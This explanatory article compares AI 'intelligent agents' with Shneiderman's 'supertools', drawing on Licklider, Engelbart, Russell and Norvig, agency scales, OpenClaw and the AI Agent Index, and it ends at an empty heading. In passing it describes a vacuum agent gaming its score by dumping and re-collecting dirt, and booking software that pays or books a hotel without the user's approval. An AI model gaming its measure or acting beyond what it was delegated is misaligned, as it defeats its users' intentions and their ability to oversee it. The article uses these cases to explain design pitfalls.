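# Intelligent agents and supertools: two ways of describing AI systems

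## What are intelligent agents and supertools?

"Intelligent agent" and "supertool" are two descriptions of software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Rebooking a cancelled flight shows how they differ. Suppose an airline cancels the evening flight from Lisbon to Vienna, and a passenger has to be in Vienna by noon the next day. She could use a program that lists the remaining flights, puts those that land before noon at the top and flags a connection with only 35 minutes to change planes. She picks a flight, the program fills in her details, and she presses the button to pay. This program could be described as a supertool. She could instead type "get me to Vienna by noon" into a program that books a flight via Frankfurt and charges her card without checking with her first. That program could be described as an intelligent agent.

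Her program fits the description of a supertool, which is software that uses AI internally to extend what a person can do, while the person directs it and answers for the result. His fits the description of an intelligent agent, which takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions towards a goal. The same AI could run inside both. People could reasonably use either term for a program that chooses the Frankfurt flight but waits for the user's approval before paying.

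"Agent" and "supertool" suggest different things about who is in control and who is responsible if Frankfurt turns out to be a mistake. Whether those suggestions are right is harder to settle than what the words mean, but the meanings also need clarifying, because "agent" has at least three.

### Three senses of "agent"

In AI textbooks, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Formal definitions add conditions about goals and about what counts as a good choice. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. So does the first passenger's program, which reads flight data and a deadline and selects the order of a list. A supertool can therefore be an intelligent agent in the textbook sense, and the two terms exclude each other only if "agent" is defined more narrowly.

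In everyday speech and in law, an agent is someone who acts for someone else. A travel agent books trips on a customer's behalf, and an estate agent sells a house for its owner. They are agents because they act for their customers, and intelligence has little to do with it. The second passenger's program also seems to be an agent in this sense, though a court might disagree.

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who contrasted agents with supertools, uses "intelligent agent" for software that its makers present as thinking and deciding like a person. The label depends on how the software is presented. For the same booking, the Frankfurt program could send a bare receipt, or it could have a name and a face and write that it "thought" the traveler would like a window seat.

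From here on, "intelligent agent" has its textbook sense, except in discussions of Shneiderman's pair of terms, where it has his. "AI agent" means a kind of product on the market in 2026, described below. The phrase "on a person's behalf" signals the everyday and legal sense of "agent."

### Shneiderman's pair

Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, helped to found the study of human-computer interaction, which looks at how people use computers and how design can make that easier. As early as 1997, he argued against self-starting software in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. The later vocabulary grew out of his claim that AI researchers have two aims, which he named in the title of a June 2020 paper, *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals: Human Emulation and Useful Applications*. That October, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) urged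 a change of language and imagery, with fewer portrayals of "intelligent autonomous teammates" and more descriptions of "powerful tool-like appliances" and of devices that a person operates from a distance.

The word "supertool" appeared a few months later in *Human Centered AI*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Shneiderman (2021) predicted that future technologies were more likely to be "what I call supertools and active appliances" than teammates, partners or collaborators. Most of his examples were already familiar. A digital camera contains a lot of AI but lets its user take the picture she wants. A navigation app shows the possible routes on a map. His grander examples included the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers and the Bloomberg Terminal, the data and trading software that much of the finance industry relies on.

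Oxford University Press published Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* in January 2022. Chapter 13 is titled "Intelligent agents and supertools", according to the table of contents on his page for the book (2021). The next three chapters pair teammates with tele-bots (machines that a person operates remotely), assured autonomy with control centers, and social robots with active appliances.

These pairs overlap considerably, and Shneiderman prefers one side of each, according to *Book Review* (2022) from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines. He allows that both views of design have value, but his terms are not neutral, because he is arguing for one view and "intelligent agent" is his name for the one he likes less.

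Shneiderman's readers also differ on what he dislikes. The HFES reviewer describes the intelligent agent as software that thinks like a human, while the philosopher Gloria Andrada, in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts supertools with *autonomous* intelligent agents. Those are two different properties. A share-trading program can place thousands of orders without anyone approving each one and need not resemble a person, while a chatty cartoon tutor can seem quite human even if it only reads out a fixed lesson. Shneiderman treats the two properties as one because he thinks they usually occur together. In the 2021 essay, he writes that the push for autonomous designs typically comes with a vision of machines that pretend to have emotions. That may have been a fair description of much AI research when he wrote it. It is less obviously true of an AI agent that edits computer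 code overnight and reports in a log file, and an objection to fake personality doesn't apply to that sort of program.

He also predicted that the dominant design strategy will be supertools that give people more control over ever more advanced automation, according to the abstract of the book's fifth chapter, *Summary and Skeptic's Corner* (2022). Cameras and maps have developed this way. The companies that now sell AI agents are betting, at least in part, on a different strategy.

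### Licklider and Engelbart

The argument is much older than these terms. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described keeping track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which included looking things up, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures before he could read off the answer in a few seconds.

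Licklider admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the "routinizable" work in between. He distinguished this from "mechanically extended man", where the operator supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends an arm or an eye, and from systems meant to be fully automatic, where people did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two unlike organisms that cannot reproduce without each other. He wanted people to think with a computer the way they think with a colleague whose competence supplements their own.

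He doubted that the arrangement would be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He estimated that the useful partnership would last fifteen years, but said it could be ten or five hundred.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, focused more on the person. His aim, defined in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), was to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His fuller 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, lists the means a culture already uses to do this: physical artifacts, language, methods and training. Engelbart proposed adding computers to the artifacts, including the computer as "a tool for the personal use of an individual", which was a radical idea at the time. He credited the resulting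 abilities to the whole system of a trained person and equipment, never to the equipment alone. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any passage the writer swept it across. Easier redrafting would let people write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards, so a small change in the equipment would change how they composed, and then what they could think through.

In that report, Engelbart made two points that bear directly on agents. First, he counted organizing and supervising as a process in its own right, which he called the executive capability. Writing a memo involves processes such as planning, composing and copying, and somebody has to call on each of them at the right moment. Second, he warned that a layman who watches a computer do something sophisticated may credit it with a mysterious power of thought, when the performance comes from simple functions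 arranged in a clever hierarchy.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces AI "teammates" back to Licklider and Shneiderman's supertools back to Engelbart. The link to Engelbart seems right, but Tong calls Licklider's computer a co-equal partner, and Licklider does not divide the work equally. In his account, people set the goals, "at least in the early years", and the computer has a clearly secondary status in diagnosis and pattern-matching. In terms of who directs whom, his symbiosis is closer to a supertool than the word "colleague" suggests.

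### How a present-day AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train the model by having it predict each next piece in an enormous collection of writing and adjusting billions of its internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. Further training steers it towards useful answers. To write a paragraph, the model adds one piece, takes the lengthened text as its new input, and repeats the process.

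On its own a language model only produces text, and text does not buy a plane ticket. An AI agent adds a second, quite ordinary program around the model, and the two run in a loop:

1. The surrounding program gives the model the user's instruction and a list of available actions, such as searching for flights, opening a web page or paying.
2. The model produces text that names one of those actions and fills in the details.
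3. The surrounding program carries out the action, for example by sending a query to an airline's booking system.
4. It adds the result to the text that the model has received so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished, when the program reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person stops it.

In the Vienna case, the first round might bring back fourteen flights. In the second, the model picks the cheapest one that lands before noon, and the airline's system returns a message that the last seat has just gone. That message becomes part of the text, and in the next round the model chooses Frankfurt, without anyone having written a rule for the missing seat. Licklider complained that the programmers of his day had to foresee every alternative, and that an unforeseen one brought the process to a halt. A language model in a loop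 usually produces *some* next step, which makes the design very useful but can also make it hard for users to predict. The program will carry out even a poor step unless somebody has built in a check.

In Engelbart's terms, the loop moves much of the executive capability from the person to the software. The first passenger decided when to search, when to stop searching and when to pay. After the second passenger asked, the software made those decisions.

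### Automation, autonomy and delegation

Automation and autonomy are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Automation is a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do. Both passengers had automation, since neither read through an airline timetable. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses its own steps or goals without a person deciding them. His program had a fair amount of autonomy over steps but very little over goals, because he had set the destination and the deadline.

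An example from Shneiderman helps distinguish automation from autonomy. He imagines two ways to help an older person with the dishes. A home robot could clear the dinner table and carry the plates to a conventional dishwasher, or a small dishwasher could be built into the table, so that the person slides the plates in after the meal. A machine washes the dishes in both cases, but only the robot has to work out where the plates are, which to lift first and what to do about a half-full glass. Shneiderman prefers the built-in dishwasher. His broader claim is that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control, which is easy to believe for a dishwasher or a camera. The claim is harder to extend to autonomy, because a person can't make a decision she has left to the machine, though she may still be able to watch the machine, interrupt it or undo what it did.

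People delegate when they hand over a task together with some of the decisions about how to do it. The second passenger delegated the choice of route, and probably the choice of price up to some sum that he never stated. How much a person delegates can differ from how much autonomy the software has. A cautious program may ask its user to make decisions that he meant to leave to it. A less cautious one might book the passenger an airport hotel because the Frankfurt flight gets in at eleven at night, even though he never delegated that decision.

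## What makes a system an intelligent agent?

The textbook definition of "agent" comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the most popular introduction to the field. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators. A sensor is whatever supplies the agent's input, such as a camera or a keyboard, and an actuator is whatever has an effect, such as a motor or a screen. This definition of an agent is so broad that several later authors have tried to narrow it.

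### From percepts to actions

Russell and Norvig call an agent's input at one moment a percept, and everything the agent has received so far its percept sequence. They describe the agent's behavior with an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. The function is written f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all percept sequences and A is the set of actions.

Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its sensors register which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One agent function for it is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Someone could write this function as a table with one row for each percept sequence, but the table grows quickly. A table covering ten steps needs 4 + 4²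 + … + 4¹⁰ rows, or about 1.4 million. They estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

An agent program produces the same behavior without the table. For the vacuum cleaner, three short rules are enough. The function is an abstract description of what the agent does, and the program is the code that does it on a particular machine. Quite different programs can implement the same function. An observer could in principle work out the function by trying inputs, which matters for tests that infer agency from behavior. But the observer would learn little about the program.

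Before building an agent, a designer has to specify its task. Russell and Norvig do this under four headings: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For an automated taxi, the performance measure rewards profit and safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips. The environment includes roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The actuators include the steering, accelerator and brakes, and the sensors include cameras and a speedometer.

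Performance measures are easy to get wrong. If the designer scores the vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it sucks up in eight hours, it can get the best score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. Giving it a point for each clean square at each moment works better. Russell and Norvig advise basing the score on the state of the world one wants rather than on the behavior one imagines will bring it about.

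### Five designs

Their first design is the simple reflex agent, which selects an action from the current percept alone. The taxi might have a rule to brake when the car in front is braking. This works when a single video frame shows whether that car is braking. Older cars have varied tail-light arrangements, so one frame may not show this, and the taxi might brake needlessly or, worse, never brake.

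A model-based agent keeps a record of things that its sensors don't currently register. An automated taxi, for example, only has to store the previous camera frame and compare it with the current one to detect that the car ahead is braking. To keep track of a car hidden behind a truck, it also needs a model of how traffic moves and how its own steering and braking change the situation. It uses this model to make a best guess about where the hidden car is.

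To decide whether to turn left at a junction, a taxi needs to know where its passenger is going as well as where the traffic is. A goal-based agent stores a description of the outcome it should reach, uses its model to predict the result of each action, and picks actions that lead to that outcome. If the passenger names a new destination, a goal-based taxi changes its behavior to suit, whereas a reflex taxi would need new rules.

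Several routes usually lead to the destination, and some are faster or safer than others. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The agent can use these numbers to trade speed against safety, and to weigh how good an outcome would be against how likely it is.

Designers can turn any of these into a learning agent. A "critic" compares results with a fixed standard, and a "learning element" then changes the part of the program that selects actions. If the taxi cuts across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the learning element can add a rule against doing that. A "problem generator" suggests experiments, such as trying out the brakes on different road surfaces.

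An AI agent built on a language model is hard to place in this sequence. The program that booked the flight via Frankfurt keeps earlier results in its text, much as a model-based agent keeps a record, and "get me to Vienna by noon" looks like a goal. But that goal is one sentence among many in the model's input. The program may have no separate component that predicts outcomes and checks them against the goal, and no explicit utility function. Russell and Norvig's designs divide the work into parts that engineers can follow, and a trained model need not be divided the same way.

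### Rationality and the two routes

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action with the highest expected performance, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designers built in. Expected performance is the average performance across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a town, and its performance measure rewards a short trip. Route A takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a drawbridge is up and the trip takes 40 minutes. Route B always takes 12 minutes. The expected time for route A is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) = 13 minutes, so a rational robot takes route B.

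Route A would have been faster on nine days out of ten, but the robot is still rational because it can't tell in advance which days those are. Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality from omniscience with the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet an old friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. He was unlucky, but crossing the street was sensible.

Rationality can also require looking before acting. If the robot could spend one minute checking a camera that reliably shows the bridge, it would take route A nine times out of ten and route B otherwise. The journey would average (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 12) = 10.2 minutes, or 11.2 with the minute for checking, so setting off on route B without checking would be irrational. The rational choice also depends on the performance measure. If there is no camera and all that matters is whether the parcel arrives within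 11 minutes, the robot should take route A, because it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and route B never does.

Now suppose a route planner on a phone has the same figures as the robot. It also calculates 13 minutes for route A and 12 for route B, and then it displays route B on a map. The two tasks compare as follows:

| | Delivery robot | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Short trip for the parcel | Short trip for the user |
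| Environment | Streets, traffic, drawbridge | The user, and the streets she travels on |
| Actuators | Motor, steering, brakes | Screen |
| Sensors | Cameras, satellite positioning | Touchscreen, satellite positioning |

The planner is as rational as the robot, and it is also as much an agent, because Russell and Norvig count displaying something on a screen as an action. Their examples include a medical diagnosis system whose only actuator is a display.

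So rationality doesn't separate intelligent agents from supertools. The robot and the planner choose the same route by the same calculation, but the robot's actuators move a vehicle along it, while the planner's draw it on a map for a person, who decides whether to follow it. She may risk the drawbridge because she knows that her sister's train leaves in 11 minutes. The robot would take that risk only if someone had included the deadline in its task.

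### The thermostat problem

A thermostat counts as an agent because Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't require learning, planning or any particular complexity. Roli's lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, adapted from their book, list thermostats alongside humans and robots.

The problem goes further than thermostats. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if an environment is whatever provides input and receives output, then every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig accept much of this. They intend the notion of an agent as a tool for analyzing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" in response to "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Their answer is reasonable for people who design software,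 but less helpful to someone who has to decide which products a rule about agents should cover.

Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents* (a different chapter with the same title), accepts that the thermostat is an agent, but not an intelligent one. He defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. An intelligent agent must also be flexible, which involves three abilities that he and Nicholas Jennings had proposed in 1995: responding to changes in good time (reactivity), taking the initiative in pursuing its goals (pro-activeness), and interacting with other agents and perhaps with people (social ability).

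The thermostat is certainly reactive, but whether it is pro-active depends on how demanding the definition is. Wooldridge notes that goal-directed behavior is easy to build, since every ordinary procedure in a program has a purpose and achieves it as long as the programmer's assumptions hold. It is much harder to build a system that pursues a goal methodically and still changes course when those assumptions fail. He compares systems that fail at this to managers who persist with a doomed project or who keep switching between projects. A thermostat seems to fail this test, since it just keeps the heating on if someone leaves the door open. It also fails on social ability, by which Wooldridge means negotiating and cooperating with others who have goals of their own. Merely exchanging data doesn't count, because millions of computers do that every day.

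These criteria exclude the thermostat, but they are hard to apply to one of Wooldridge's own examples of an intelligent agent, a space probe that handles unexpected events far from Earth. It isn't clear whom the probe would negotiate with. If reporting to the ground crew counts as social ability, then a thermostat that reports to a phone app has it too.

Franklin and Graesser were more concerned with excluding ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, following its own agenda and affecting what it will sense in the future. The agenda can consist of goals supplied by a designer. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails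 for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as the user types might qualify.

A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it later measures. They acknowledge this, add that a bacterium qualifies too, and accept both results as the risk of committing to a definition.

Franklin and Graesser's definition, unlike Russell and Norvig's, can separate the delivery robot from the route planner. When the robot moves, its cameras show a different street. A planner that answers one query and stops is more like the payroll program. But by the definition's wording, a navigation app that stays on for the whole drive is an agent, even though the driver is steering. The app displays a turn, the driver takes it, and this changes the app's next position reading. Franklin and Graesser say in their discussion that an agent needs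 nobody else to interpret and use its output, which would exclude the app, but they left this condition out of the definition.

### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, gave up on a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
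- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve some particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

To write a literature review with a search engine, the user types queries, opens papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would search for papers and compile the review itself, and the user wouldn't need to be able to specify which papers were relevant.

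On this account, the thermostat can be placed near the bottom of the scale rather than excluded. It acts directly on the room and has a measurable target, but someone specified exactly how it should react, and it plans nothing. The delivery robot and the route planner are equal on three of the characteristics, but the robot has a more direct impact. The robot is therefore more agentic, which seems right.

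A weakness of this account is that Chan and colleagues don't say how to weigh the four characteristics against each other. For example, a program that spends three days planning and compiling a literature review for a person to read has more freedom over its method and plans further ahead than a delivery robot that follows a fixed route drawn by an engineer. The robot has a more direct impact, though, and the account gives no way to decide which of the two is more agentic.

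Their treatment of factory robots is also puzzling. They write that these robots are autonomous but do not have agency, because the robots work strictly within a factory and affect only the intended product. But a robot arm that welds a car door acts on the world with no human in between, so a graded account should presumably give it a little agency.

Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy" has several meanings. For Chan and colleagues, it corresponds most closely to directness of impact, and for Wooldridge it means acting without intervention by humans or other systems. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own percepts. They give the example of a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging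 the nest. A welding robot that keeps welding after the car door has fallen off the line is autonomous in Wooldridge's sense but has about as little autonomy as the beetle in Russell and Norvig's. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, still cites Russell and Norvig's usage to explain what it means for a system to pursue a goal autonomously.

### Testing the criteria on OpenClaw

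OpenClaw is an open-source assistant from early 2026 that runs on the user's own machine and connects a language model to messaging apps. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes connecting it to WhatsApp and giving it access to a calendar. Suppose a user with this setup asks OpenClaw to arrange dinner with her friend Tom next week.

OpenClaw satisfies Russell and Norvig's definition, as almost anything does. It also satisfies Franklin and Graesser's, because it can send Tom a message and receive his answer as input, and because it keeps running over time. According to its documentation, a feature called the heartbeat starts a new turn of the model every 30 minutes by default, so OpenClaw can raise anything that needs attention even if nobody has written to it.

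Whether a timer amounts to initiative is debatable. Discussing an IBM definition of agents, Franklin and Graesser wondered about a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month. That program would do the same thing every time, but OpenClaw's model chooses at each heartbeat whether to raise something and what to raise, which is closer to what Wooldridge means by pro-activeness.

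OpenClaw is reactive to messages, but it might not detect other events until the next heartbeat, which can be up to half an hour later. That delay is fine for arranging dinner but could be too long if a flight is cancelled and the alternative has one seat left. As for social ability, if Tom can't come on Tuesday and OpenClaw agrees on Thursday with him, it has carried out a small negotiation of the kind Wooldridge had in mind. How reliably it does this depends on the language model.

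On Chan and colleagues' scale, the dinner request is heavily underspecified, since the user hasn't named a day, a restaurant or any wording for the message. OpenClaw's impact is direct if it messages Tom before she has read the draft, and less direct if she approves each one. The task has a clear enough goal, although "arrange dinner" is not much of a *quantifiable* objective. Long-term planning is the most doubtful of the four characteristics. OpenClaw may have to keep an evening free, wait two days for a reply and then book a table. Restarting a model every half hour doesn't guarantee that its decisions will be consistent over that time.

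OpenClaw is also only partly a learning agent. Using it doesn't change the numbers inside the language model, but it stores its memory in text files, so a note that Tom is vegetarian can affect which restaurant it picks next time.

### How an index of AI agents draws the line

People who keep track of AI agents have to decide what to include, and a thermostat obviously doesn't belong on their list. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 products and explicitly declined to choose among definitions of "agent" or to offer a new one. For the index's first edition, the compilers had based their selection on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, according to the AI Agent Index website. The new edition has four slightly different properties, and a product must have all of them:

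- Autonomy: it can perform most of a task independently, though it may still need a person for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts. In practice it must be able to take at least three actions through other software, known as tool calls, on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them.
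- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The generality requirement probably owes a lot to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which treats generality and goal complexity as matters of degree. Its scale of generality runs from highly specialized agents to ones that can move between domains. The index turns these gradations into cutoffs, with some odd results. The program that rebooked the passenger via Frankfurt has autonomy, makes well over three tool calls and spends money, but if it can only book flights, it isn't general enough for the index. On Chan and colleagues' account, it would be quite agentic.

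Choosing three tool calls over two or five is somewhat arbitrary, but other people can check whether a product meets the criterion. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the products behave. Inclusion in the index is therefore better evidence of what a company has built and advertised than of how reliably the product pursues a goal.

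Public bodies have not settled on a definition either. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and compares them with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and argues that legal definitions regularly confuse a model's capabilities with the architecture around it. This is a fair complaint, since the same language model can sit inside a simple chatbot or inside an agent with access to a credit card.

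The same product can also be more of an agent for one request than for another. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy on five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Chat products with agentic tools can cover most of that range. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of Austria is using it at level 1, where the user directs everything. If she then tells it in the same chat to buy her a ticket there, it can work at level 4, going through the airline's website and stopping for her approval at the checkout.

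## How is a supertool designed, and does it amplify its user?

Unlike an ordinary tool, a supertool has to do a great deal of work automatically, but its user still has to be in charge of it. Shneiderman argued in 2020 that a machine can become more automated without its user losing control, though many engineers have assumed otherwise. Most of his design advice follows from that argument. He also claims that supertools amplify the people who use them, which researchers can check by comparing what people achieve with and without AI.

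### Control and automation as separate dimensions

The best-known version of the older assumption is a list of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The six levels the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. On both lists, a designer who wants more automation has to accept less human control. Shneiderman admits that he repeated this one-dimensional view in his own textbook.

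He replaced the line with a square. Automation increases from left to right, and human control increases from bottom to top. He illustrates the four corners with four ways of giving a hospital patient pain medication:

- **Low automation, low control:** A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals.
- **High automation, low control:** Software varies the dose by the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from sensors on the body, though the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.
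- **Low automation, high control:** The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. The device then locks, typically for six to ten minutes, to prevent an overdose.
- **High automation, high control:** The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease. Staff in a control center monitor hundreds of these devices.

The second and third devices support Shneiderman's point that a designer can add automation without giving the patient any say, or give her a say without adding much automation. The fourth is less clear-cut, because the patient decides when to ask for relief but the software decides how much she gets. A well-chosen dose helps her if she wants to control her pain, but if she wants to control how much morphine she gets, she has handed that decision to the software. Control and automation can therefore increase together,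 but only if the software takes over decisions that the user doesn't mind losing or can easily take back.

A piano belongs at the top left of the square because it automates very little and the pianist decides which notes sound, when and how loudly. Shneiderman groups piano playing with cycling and baking as activities that people do partly for the satisfaction of getting better at them. A player piano, which reads the notes from a paper roll, would save the pianist effort but deprive her of that satisfaction.

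An airbag belongs at the bottom right. It has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, so the driver has no time to approve or cancel it. Shneiderman accepts full computer control in cases like this, as long as the makers test the device extensively and keep monitoring it in use.

He puts the phone camera at the top right, with the elevator. The camera adjusts itself many times before each picture, and the user still chooses what to photograph, when to press the button and whether to keep the result.

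His 2020 diagram doesn't include a chatbot. ChatGPT clearly belongs on the right, the high-automation side, because it can write several paragraphs from one line of instruction. Its height, which represents human control, is harder to judge. The user picks the topic, can stop a reply halfway, and can edit the text before anyone else sees it, but she can't tell in advance what the reply will contain and may not know what else she could have asked for. It seems fair to place ChatGPT around the middle of the right-hand side, or near the bottom if she forwards the text without reading it. Tong places a fully autonomous "auto-pilot" for writing at high automation and low control, which fits that last case.

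Tong also places a word processor with a spell checker at low automation and low control. The low control rating is hard to accept, because a writer can ignore every red underline, and Shneiderman gives spell checking as an example of automation that preserves the user's control. Disagreements like this are hard to resolve because neither axis has agreed units, and Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research. For now, the diagram can show designers that they have more than one direction to move in, but a product's exact position on it is a matter of judgment.

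Shneiderman considers both excessive automation and excessive human control dangerous. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. He counts some limits on the user's control as good design, such as self-cleaning ovens that lock their doors above 600 degrees Fahrenheit and cars that won't start until the driver has passed a breath test.

### Comprehensible, predictable, controllable

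Shneiderman says an interface should be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. An interface is comprehensible if the user can see what the system is doing and what she can do next. It's predictable if she can tell what an action will do before she takes it. It's controllable if she can get the system to do what she wants, and can stop it or undo the result when it does something else.

An elevator meets all three. A person waiting on the ground floor sees two buttons, and the one she presses lights up. A display shows which floor the elevator has reached, so she knows roughly how long she'll have to wait. Inside, she presses 7 and can be confident that the elevator will take her to the seventh floor. She doesn't need to know anything about the software that decides which elevator to send and moves the empty ones according to the time of day. Firefighters and furniture movers can override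 the normal program, a feature that the US National Academies (2022) also recommend for systems that contain AI.

Shneiderman turns the three requirements into more specific rules. The display should continuously show the objects that matter and the actions available. Actions should be quick, small and reversible. The system should acknowledge each action, show its progress and report when it has finished. He applies these rules to the household thermostat, which shows the current temperature next to the chosen one and lights up or makes a noise when the heating comes on. He considers the thermostat, which barely passed as an agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook, a decent example of automation under human control.

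Shneiderman's designs are a compromise that uses AI internally but gives the user clear choices. The idea is older than today's AI. In 1997, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* compared a good interface to a car's ignition: the driver turns a key, and complex algorithms in the engine-control computer handle temperature and air pressure. In the modern version, AI can set the defaults, adjust to the situation and recommend options, while the person chooses among visible alternatives.

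The compromise also affects how much a system has to explain. Many researchers try to make AI explain its decisions after it has made them. Shneiderman (2021) thinks it is better to prevent the need for explanations by using visual control panels that let people follow the process as it happens. A traveler who has filtered a list of flights by price and arrival time already knows why a particular flight is at the top, but if a program showed her only one flight, she would have to ask why it was chosen.

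Of the three requirements, predictability is the hardest for AI to meet. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts the deterministic output of older automated systems with the output of AI systems, which is probabilistic and depends on context. An elevator has a short list of floors, but a language model can produce an enormous number of replies and may answer the same question differently each time, so clear buttons aren't enough to make it predictable. Xu concludes that an AI system can be both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and the final authority. Shneiderman rejects the word "collaborator" but would also give people final authority.

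### The phone camera, function by function

The phone camera is Shneiderman's most convincing example, partly because so many people have used one. Its functions divide up as follows:

| Function | What is automatic | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The screen updates as the phone moves | Where to stand, what to include, how far to zoom |
| Focus | The camera picks a point and focuses on it | Whether to touch a different point |
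| Light | The camera sets the exposure and copes with very bright and very dark areas | Whether to adjust brightness and contrast afterwards |
| Steadiness | The camera compensates for shaking hands | Usually nothing |
| Flash | On the automatic setting, the camera decides whether to fire | On, off or automatic |
| Mode | The camera does the processing that each mode needs | Portrait, panorama, video, slow motion or time lapse |
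| Shutter | The camera records the image | When to press |
| Editing | The software carries out the change | Filters, cropping, red-eye removal, and whether to keep the picture |

The user's control varies a lot from row to row, from complete control over the shutter to practically none over the correction for shaking hands. This hardly bothers anyone, because nearly everyone wants to decide when to take the picture and few people want a say in how their phone corrects for shaking. The design works because its makers guessed correctly which decisions people care about. A professional photographer may care about more of them, in which case the same camera gives her less of the control she wants.

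Automatic focus sometimes picks the wrong subject. In Shneiderman's example, the camera focuses on a nearby bush when the user wants the person standing behind it. He says "knowledgeable users" can refocus the camera by touching the person's face on the screen. The word "knowledgeable" is important because an override only helps people who know it exists.

The preview matters a lot here because it shows the user approximately what she'll get before she presses the button, so she can notice the blurred face and correct it at once. If she misses it, she can look at the result for a second and easily take another picture. Many other uses of AI don't have these advantages. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a 40-page contract would have to read the contract to find out whether the summary leaves out an important clause. The second passenger's booking program could show him a plan before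 it pays for the Frankfurt flight, as a kind of preview. Once it has paid, undoing the mistake may cost him a cancellation fee.

### A control panel for ChatGPT

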